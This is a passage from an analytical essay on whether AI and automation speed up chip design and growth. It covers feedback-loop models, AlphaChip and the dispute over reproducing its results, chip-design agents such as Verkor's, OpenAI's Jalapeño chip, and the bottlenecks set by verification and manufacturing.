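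How much past growth came from automation depends on whether one counts only the switch from worker to machine or also the machine's later improvement. A firm switches when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch itself saves nothing and adds nothing to growth. The gain comes afterward, as the machine keeps improving. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of the productivity growth in private business would not have happened.

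The paper calls the estimates preliminary, and they are sensitive to the rate of automation. If the true rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the lower bound on the gap in private business would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1.

The computer sector also fits the theory less well than the economy as a whole does. Its productivity grew by 12.8 percent a year from 1987 to 2017, and the paper attributes at least a fifth of that growth to automation after 1987. Up to 9 percentage points a year could come from the baseline, which includes better products. But these accounts measure how firms make computers and provide little information about the research that improves them.

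Computers' share of income is simpler evidence that tasks complement each other. Chips have about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, according to Jones and Tonetti, yet computers' share of income in American private business rose only from 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. The price of computing fell faster than firms found uses for more of it. At a 3 percent share, one percent more computing raises output by about 0.03 percent. This is an average for the whole economy, and chip designers surely depend on computers more than most firms do.

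### Simulated futures and two objections

Automation does accelerate growth in Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future, in which machines also take over research. If machines keep improving as they have in private business, growth rises slowly, from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer sector, growth starts at 4.2 percent and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

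The computer industry improved this fast, but its growth did not explode. One likely reason is that it bought much of what it needed, including buildings and engineers' time, from the wider economy, where machines improved more slowly.

The large difference between the two simulations supports the objection that the exercise bases the pace of automation on the past. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses a different model, assumes full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere, and gets infinite growth within six years. It finds that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists chips and chip-design tools as an earlier feedback loop, and suggests that AI may differ because it replaces people on a growing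 share of research tasks. But the share of design tasks done by programs grew at Intel too. Projects stayed long because the remaining work grew with the chip, so to differ, AI would have to take over work faster than new work appears.

The other objection is that tasks depend on each other. In the model, a firm automates one task at a time and gains nothing at the moment of the switch. In practice, a program that does one step may save little if people have to prepare its input and check its output. Once programs can do the whole chain, the handovers between steps disappear and the firm gains a lot at once. For example, Intel's tools for the 486 turned a written description of the control logic into a finished layout. Intel gained from this only once, and the project still took about three years. Automating chains of tasks therefore makes progress less even, and it can accelerate progress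 for long only if each automated chain makes the next one easier to automate.

### Adding up the loops

The task models explain why the loop can be weak, but they don't estimate how strong it is for chips. The research-effort data put its strength at about 0.8, below the threshold of 1. Cunningham and colleagues tentatively place AI research below its threshold too. They estimate that each additional point on a common index of AI capabilities has recently raised research productivity by perhaps 9 percent, while self-sustaining acceleration would require 15 percent.

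These models also include money in the feedback loop, because better technology earns revenue that pays for more research. For chips, this could help explain why growth was so steady. Transistor counts grew by 35 percent a year and research effort by 6.8 percent. If a one percent improvement in chips raised research effort by 0.1 percent through higher sales, chip progress would add 3.5 percentage points a year to the growth of research effort. If growth in the rest of the economy supplied the other 3.3 points, transistor growth would settle at 35 percent a year even if the feedback strength were not exactly 1. When growth is temporarily faster than that, the problems get harder faster than research effort rises, and growth slows again. A small deviation takes about 20 years to shrink by half, so an unusually fast decade is still possible.

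If higher chip sales instead paid for all the extra research, the loop through money would have a strength of about 0.2. Adding this to the 0.8 gives a total of 1. This case is less likely, because the industry also drew customers and engineers from a growing economy.

### Delay and rising difficulty

Improvements also take time to come back around the loop. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds a model in which better technology raises research productivity only after a delay, while each advance makes the next one harder. Whether a small improvement grows or fades over successive cycles depends on this ratio:

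*R* = (potential gain × fraction that gets through) / rate at which progress gets harder

The "fraction that gets through" accounts for gains lost along the way. At TSMC, for example, only a small part of the gain from faster mask calculation reached production.

If technology is measured on a logarithmic scale, *R* equals *h*/*d*, the help from computers divided by the growing difficulty. In the earlier example, where computers took up 10 percent of research budgets, *h* was about 0.1 and *d* about 0.3, so *R* is roughly a third. If computers took up 30 percent, *R* would be about 0.6. *R* cannot reach 1 in this calculation because, with the measured *b* of about 0.2, *d* is always larger than *h*.

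The length of the delay does not change the threshold, but it limits how fast an improvement can grow when *R* is above 1. The fastest possible rate is ln *R* divided by the delay. If *R* is 1.2 and the delay is the half year that Burtsev assumes for AI, a small improvement could double about every two years. With a delay of four years, roughly the time between Intel's early processors, doubling would take at least 15 years, or at least 57 years if *R* were 1.05. A long delay could therefore have hidden a chip loop that was barely above the threshold, but probably not one that was well above it.

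More money and people speed up progress in this model without changing *R*. As a technology approaches its limits, rising difficulty can stop self-amplification until a new approach creates more room for improvement. The numbers in Burtsev's scenarios are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities directly.

Extending the analysis to several organisations makes Tim Tyler's point about the wider loop more precise. If Intel and an equipment maker each have an *R* of 0.6 from their own improvements, and each gains another 0.5 from the other's, their combined *R* is 1.1, although neither could sustain amplification alone.

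### Better chips and more chips

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, separates two loops that people often treat as one. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research that makes chips better, and the new designs and methods take months to reach factories and finished chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more factories to make more chips, which takes years.

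Forethought estimates that each doubling of hardware research has brought about five doublings of computing power per dollar. This nearly matches the ratio of 5 that Bloom and colleagues found for transistors, yet Forethought puts the chance that the chip-technology loop alone would accelerate progress at about 65 percent. These findings are compatible because Forethought assumes that AI does all the intellectual work, so doubling computing power could provide up to twice as many researchers. In the past, it gave the same engineers better tools. The 65 percent is a rough judgement, and Forethought expects each doubling of research to bring fewer than five doublings of computing power per dollar when thinking speeds up but experiments do not.

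The production loop can continue without new ideas, because twice as many robots could build twice as many robots and factories. The chip industry never had such a loop. Computers controlled factory equipment, but people and firms outside the industry still had to construct the buildings, make the machines and provide the money.

### The links from one computer to the next

The path from a faster computer back to a faster computer has several links, and researchers have measured some much better than others:

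| Link | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Faster computers speed up simulation | newer machines ran Intel's Pentium 4 model 6 to 10 times faster than the oldest ones | measured |
| Faster simulation makes an engineering step cheaper or shorter | 20 to 50 percent improvement for masks at TSMC | measured for one step, reported by the seller |
| Better steps raise the output of all chip engineers | estimates from about 0.01 (Yudkowsky) to nearly 1 (Jed, for design only) | guessed |
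| Faster simulation brings new nodes forward | no direct measurement | guessed |
| More research effort raises transistor counts | about five doublings of transistors per doubling of effort | measured, but sensitive to what counts as research |
| More transistors make processors faster | performance rose with the 0.37th power of the count, after correcting for gate speed | measured for 1985 to 2012 |
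| Better chips bring in more research money | research effort rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014 | amount measured, cause guessed |

The strength of the whole path is the product of the strengths of its links, so it can't be calculated from them if one is unknown. Estimates for engineers' output alone differ by a factor of 100. The overall feedback strength is easier to estimate, because transistor counts and research budgets reflect the combined effect of every link.

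Chip firms could narrow the range without slowing down any engineers. If they recorded how much of each research budget went to computing, the cost-share rule would give a first estimate of how much computers helped. For AI companies, Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If chip managers expected little from more computing alone but a great deal from both together, the number of researchers would be limiting progress.

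## 2020 to 2026: machine learning and AI agents in chip design

Older design programs follow rules that people wrote, so engineers still did the tasks for which nobody could write good rules. A machine-learning program learns its own rules from examples or by trial and error, and can take over some of these tasks. If such programs take over work faster than larger chips create it, chip projects should get shorter with each generation, which did not happen with earlier tools.

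### How AlphaChip places blocks

Engineers often still placed macros, the large finished blocks of a chip such as memory arrays, themselves. In *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google trained a neural network to place them using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score, and adjusts itself to make actions that led to high scores more likely. Google later named the method AlphaChip.

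AlphaChip divides the chip's area into a grid, groups the small gates into clusters, and places the macros one at a time:

- The state is what the program knows before each move, namely which components connect to each other, where it has put the earlier macros, and which macro comes next.
- The action is the choice of a grid cell for that macro.
- The reward comes only after the last macro. A conventional program then positions the clusters of gates, and AlphaChip calculates a cost for the whole arrangement. The reward is the negative of this cost.

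The cost is a quick estimate, because completing a real layout after every attempt would take far too long. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, calculate it as follows:

cost = wire length + ½ × density + ½ × congestion

Density measures how crowded the components are, and congestion does the same for the wires. In the main comparison, on one small 7 nm test design where a lower score was better, AlphaChip's arrangement scored 0.950 and the one from simulated annealing, the method Intel used for the 386, scored 0.928.

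Annealing starts from scratch on every chip, whereas AlphaChip can use what it learned on earlier ones. Google first trained it on 20 other blocks. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that on an open-source processor core, an untrained version needed 48 hours to come close to what the trained version produced in six hours. In principle, each chip Google designs can make the program better at designing the next.

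In a 2021 article in *Nature*, the Google team claimed that AlphaChip needed less than six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those of human experts in power consumption, speed and area. Google also used AlphaChip layouts in its AI processors, called TPUs. Goldie and colleagues count 10 in one generation, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that, and say AlphaChip's lead over human experts grew each time.

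### Attempts to reproduce the results

Cheng and colleagues first tested the method for a 2023 conference paper and found that simulated annealing and human experts did better. Goldie and colleagues replied that this had not been a test of their method, because Cheng's team had skipped the training on earlier blocks, collected experience with 26 parallel processes instead of 512, and stopped the training too early. The team's test designs were also for 45 and 12 nm nodes, while Google's blocks were for nodes below 7 nm.

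Cheng and colleagues then repeated the work to address most of these objections. They started from the trained network that Google had released in 2024, used about ten times as many parallel processes as before, trained for twice as long as Google recommended, and added 7 nm designs. They completed each layout with a commercial program so that they could measure the result as well as the estimated cost. The table gives their figures for a four-core processor at 7 nm. The timing shortfall is the total lateness of signals on paths that miss their deadline.

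| Method | Wire in the finished layout | Timing shortfall | Time to place the macros |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, trained by Google | 8.9 m | 1,449 ns | 58 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 7.3 m | 425 ns | 10 hours |
| Commercial placer from Cadence | 6.1 m | 240 ns | 39 minutes |
| Human experts | 6.5 m | 357 ns | under 12 hours |

This was one of AlphaChip's weaker results. Across the nine combinations of design and node, annealing produced shorter wiring than AlphaChip in seven, but AlphaChip had the smaller timing shortfall in more than half. Cadence's program produced the shortest wiring in eight. AlphaChip used by far the most computing power, with eight graphics processors and hundreds of processor threads.

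The score that AlphaChip tries to minimize predicted the quality of the finished chip poorly. Among 30 good AlphaChip arrangements of one design, the rank correlation between this score and final wire length was 0.40, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The score's correlation with each of the two timing measures was below 0.1. A program can therefore get much better at lowering the score without making the chip much faster.

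Goldie and colleagues consider the comparison with Cadence unfair because Cadence's software is secret, is newer than their method, and could have borrowed from it. Cheng and colleagues checked this on one design and found that Cadence's 2019 version, which came out before AlphaChip, also produced shorter wiring. Google says AlphaChip won most rounds against two commercial placers in a blind internal test in 2020, but the software licences forbid publishing the details.

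*Nature* reviewed the article after complaints and upheld it in 2024. As of November 2025, Google had still not released all the code and data, so nobody outside the company could repeat the results on Google's TPU blocks. AlphaChip may well be good at laying out those blocks, since it trained on similar ones, but the public evidence does not support the claim that it beats older methods in general.

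The dispute is not very important for the pace of progress. According to the dates in Google's reply, the three TPU generations went to manufacture in August 2020, September 2021 and October 2022. The interval stayed at 13 months while the number of AlphaChip layouts rose from 10 to 25, although three chips of different complexity are weak evidence. Macro placement is also a small part of a project. The human experts in the tests needed less than 12 hours per design, although real projects repeat the step whenever the design changes.

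### Searching through tool settings

Commercial software applies machine learning to a different problem, choosing the settings for synthesis, placement and routing programs. These settings control things such as how tightly to pack gates or how hard to work on slow paths, and engineers used to choose them from experience. Twenty settings with three options each give about 3.5 billion combinations. In 2020 Synopsys introduced DSO.ai, which searches through such combinations, and Cadence followed with Cerebrus in 2021. These programs run the layout tools with several combinations, compare the speed, power and area of the results, predict which other combinations look promising, and try those.

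The search uses spare computers to find better chip designs, but with steeply diminishing returns. If randomly chosen settings give chip speeds that follow a bell curve, the best of 10 runs is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Each tenfold increase in computing adds less than the one before. A search that learns from earlier runs needs fewer of them, but it cannot find a better chip than the layout tools can produce.

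### Agents that write and test hardware

By 2026, the most ambitious tools were agents, programs in which a large language model plans the work, writes code, runs other software, and reads the results to decide what to do next. In chip design, an agent can write a circuit in a hardware description language, generate tests, run the simulator, work out why a test failed, and fix the code.

Wang describes how early benchmarks for such systems tested whether a model could write a short piece of Verilog that behaved correctly. Later ones required models to repair bugs in real hardware projects, and CLOSER-Bench covers the path from specification to physical layout within a fixed budget. Models still have difficulty on these newer benchmarks when the parts of a design have to work together.

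Verkor, a company that develops chip-design agents, has published the most detailed examples. In December 2025 its system took about 12 hours to design a simple processor that could run Linux. *Design Conductor* (2026) argues that an agent must handle the whole process through to the finished layout, because Amdahl's law would otherwise limit the savings. The company later conceded that this version needed very precise specifications and was more a tireless implementer than a true designer. Open-source processors of the same type may also have been in the model's training data, although Verkor dismisses this objection.

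*Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes a newer version of the agent that took on a harder job. The agent started with about a page of instructions, a research paper on compressing an AI model's working memory, and existing software for the method. It worked for about 80 hours without help and produced an accelerator with 5,129 arithmetic units. As far as Verkor knows, nobody had built hardware for this method before, so the agent had no finished design to copy. It laid the circuit out for a reprogrammable chip and for a 16 nm process. In the 16 nm process, the circuit would take up an estimated 5.7 square millimetres, less than 1 percent of the area of the largest chip that a factory can print in one exposure.

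Checking took up much of the work, as it does for human teams. The agent spent a lot of its effort explaining small numerical differences between its circuit and the reference software, and found one real error this way. For lack of simulation servers, it could test the complete AI model only on inputs of 64 tokens (word fragments), though real inputs can have many thousands. On a much smaller job, a circuit that adds and subtracts, it spent most of its effort on 918,000 test cases. It also searched the layout tools' settings and reached a clock rate of 896 MHz, above the 800 MHz Verkor had asked for.

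Krishna and colleagues show layouts but do not report a manufactured chip. All the examples come from the company that sells the system, which also chose the four designs it presented.

Agents seem to do better when they don't write the hardware description directly. *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (2026) recommends that an agent describe the behaviour in an ordinary programming language such as C++, that a conventional compiler translate this into hardware, and that the agent then refine the result. Language models are trained on far more software than circuit descriptions, and the human-written compiler schedules each operation. The best results therefore still depend on older design automation.

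The large toolmakers also report big time savings. Synopsys claims that its agents produce a checked hardware description up to 50 times faster in one selected workflow, and Cadence says it cut one checking loop from five weeks to less than a day. Wang warns against comparing or multiplying these figures, because the companies used different tasks, starting points, staffing and standards for accepting the results. Even a 50-fold speedup cannot save more of the project's time than that workflow originally took.

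### OpenAI's Jalapeño chip

The strongest evidence for a change of pace is Jalapeño, a chip for running trained AI models that OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom presented in June 2026. Shilov (2026), in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, describes it as about as large as a single exposure allows, and TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* reports that TSMC makes it on a 3 nm process. OpenAI (2026) said that the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which the company believed was a record for an advanced chip of this kind, and that its AI models sped up parts of the work.

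The nine months began with the first hardware description, according to Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*. Other accounts start counting earlier. Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026) gives the time from the first architecture to the first chip, and the newsletter SemiAnalysis counts from the hiring of the team:

| From | To | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
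| First hardware description | Tape-out | 9 months | Tom's Hardware, Infobae |
| Hiring of the first team members | Tape-out | about 16 months | SemiAnalysis |
| First architecture | First chip | under 20 months | Infobae |

OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, compares the nine months with 18 months to two years for earlier projects, many of which reused existing designs. The comparison is fair only if the times for those projects are also counted from the first hardware description. *Design Conductor* gives 18 to 36 months for an advanced chip. Counted from the hiring of the team, Jalapeño took only slightly less than 18 months, which is still quick for a company that had never designed such a chip.

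The engineers wrote much of the chip with XLS, an open-source tool that turns code much like ordinary software into Verilog. This let AI models propose and change parts of the design as software, and the engineers checked the results. Infobae reports that AI also made some of the matrix units 10 percent smaller than a version people had optimised. When the first chips arrived in May 2026, AI models rewrote the software for one calculation and raised its speed from 0.3 percent of the chip's theoretical limit to 89 percent in about 40 hours. Republic World's *'We Made a Chip, and It Is Fast'* quotes OpenAI as saying that AI shortened the cycles of design, measurement and verification, but does not say how much time it saved on each.

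It is unknown how much of the speed came from AI, since nobody designed the same chip without it. OpenAI also credits Broadcom's experience in physical design and close cooperation with its own software engineers. An AI accelerator repeats the same circuits many times, which reduces the design work whatever tools the engineers use. Simplicity similarly reduced the design work for Berkeley's RISC I.

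The team averaged fewer than 100 people. That probably excludes Broadcom's engineers, who did most of the physical design, so the number is hard to compare with the hundreds who usually work on an advanced chip. Ho said AI had made engineers much more productive but had not replaced them.

In tests that OpenAI published in August, the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt as the systems it was compared with. The first version ran real programs, but the company also made a revised version that, according to Tom's Hardware, delivers up to 25 percent more performance per watt.

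### Writing, accepting and manufacturing

OpenAI measured how long it took to reach tape-out, while the toolmakers mostly measure how quickly a program produces code. Wang separates three durations that such claims tend to mix up: the time to build a new or changed design, the time to gather enough evidence to accept it, and the time to manufacture it and observe how it behaves. These durations overlap and do not shorten at the same rate.

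Accepting a design change takes longer than writing it, even when the change is small. Suppose an agent speeds up a data buffer by adding a storage stage. The new version passes all the old tests, but if the next circuit stops taking data at the wrong moment, the buffer accepts one item too many and loses it. If the agent misunderstood the requirement, any new tests it writes may repeat the mistake, so someone else has to decide what the buffer should do.

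A fast agent can also produce more candidates than a company can check. Five servers that each take two hours to check a candidate can check 60 a day. If agents produce 100 a day, the queue grows by 40 a day, and a good candidate may wait behind many useless ones.

Wang thinks the most neglected question is how much of the evidence from earlier checks a change makes obsolete. In an invented example, a change takes 20 hours to write, 10 to review and 70 to check. Writing it 20 times faster cuts the total from 100 hours to 81. If only a quarter of the checks also have to run again, and keeping track of them takes 4 hours, the total falls to 32.5 hours. This larger saving is not always possible, because changing a single line can move gates and wires all over the chip, and then every timing check has to run again.

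To tell whether chip design is getting faster, one would need to know how many accepted changes engineers complete per month, over many years and at a constant standard. According to Wang, no comparable public record of this exists. Wang's paper is one independent researcher's perspective and contains no experiments on real projects, but its main point about measurement is sound, and it applies to Jalapeño as much as to the toolmakers' claims.

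### Months in the factory, years for a node

Faster design does not shorten manufacturing. Wang cites a 2021 industry estimate of 14 to 20 weeks to process wafers on advanced nodes. If a chip takes four months to manufacture, cutting its design time from 18 months to nine shortens the total from 22 months to 13. Halving the design time again saves only another four and a half months.

New nodes take even longer to develop. TSMC had been producing 3 nm chips in volume since late 2022, well before OpenAI finished its design. AI tools may let more companies design chips for an existing node, and do so more often, but the number of transistors that fit on a chip rises only when the factory gets a new process. Forethought expects AI to automate process research later than software research because the tasks are more varied and researchers can test ideas only with physical experiments. Apprentices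 also learn much of the work directly from experienced engineers, and that knowledge never reaches AI companies' training data.

There is little evidence that AI has sped up process development itself. The clearest case is the faster calculation of masks at TSMC, but the speedup comes mainly from running known calculations on graphics processors. An industry analysis that Wang cites links AI to 3 to 5 percent more output from factory equipment in selected uses, and to shorter reviews of process changes. More output per machine makes chips cheaper, but it does not make a new node arrive sooner. In testing, a study at the chipmaker NXP proposed dropping 42 to 74 percent of the tests for some chips. This would not necessarily cut testing time by the same percentage, because some tests take much longer than others. A dropped test might also have caught a rare defect.

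### Signs of a break with the past

Four developments would show that the newest tools had changed the old pattern, and by October 2026 the evidence for them was mixed:

| Sign | Evidence by October 2026 | Observed? |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter intervals between tape-outs at equal complexity | Jalapeño's nine months of design, but no second chip yet to measure an interval | not yet, one promising project |
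| Smaller teams | fewer than 100 people at OpenAI, probably without Broadcom's engineers | reported once |
| More chips right at first silicon | 5 percent in the 2026 Wilson survey, down from 14 percent in 2024 | no, the figure fell |
| Faster node development | TSMC took two years from 7 to 5 nm and about three from 3 to 2 nm | no, the intervals grew |

The fall in first-silicon success is evidence against the idea that better tools have already made checking easier across the industry, though it does not prove that AI tools make chips worse.

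A single short project would also fit the old pattern, in which a new tool saved a lot of work once, as Intel's automation of the 486's control logic did. For progress to accelerate, OpenAI's next chip would have to take clearly less than nine months at the same or greater complexity, and the chip after that would have to take even less time. When asked whether the time would get shorter still, Ho said it depends on what you are trying to do.
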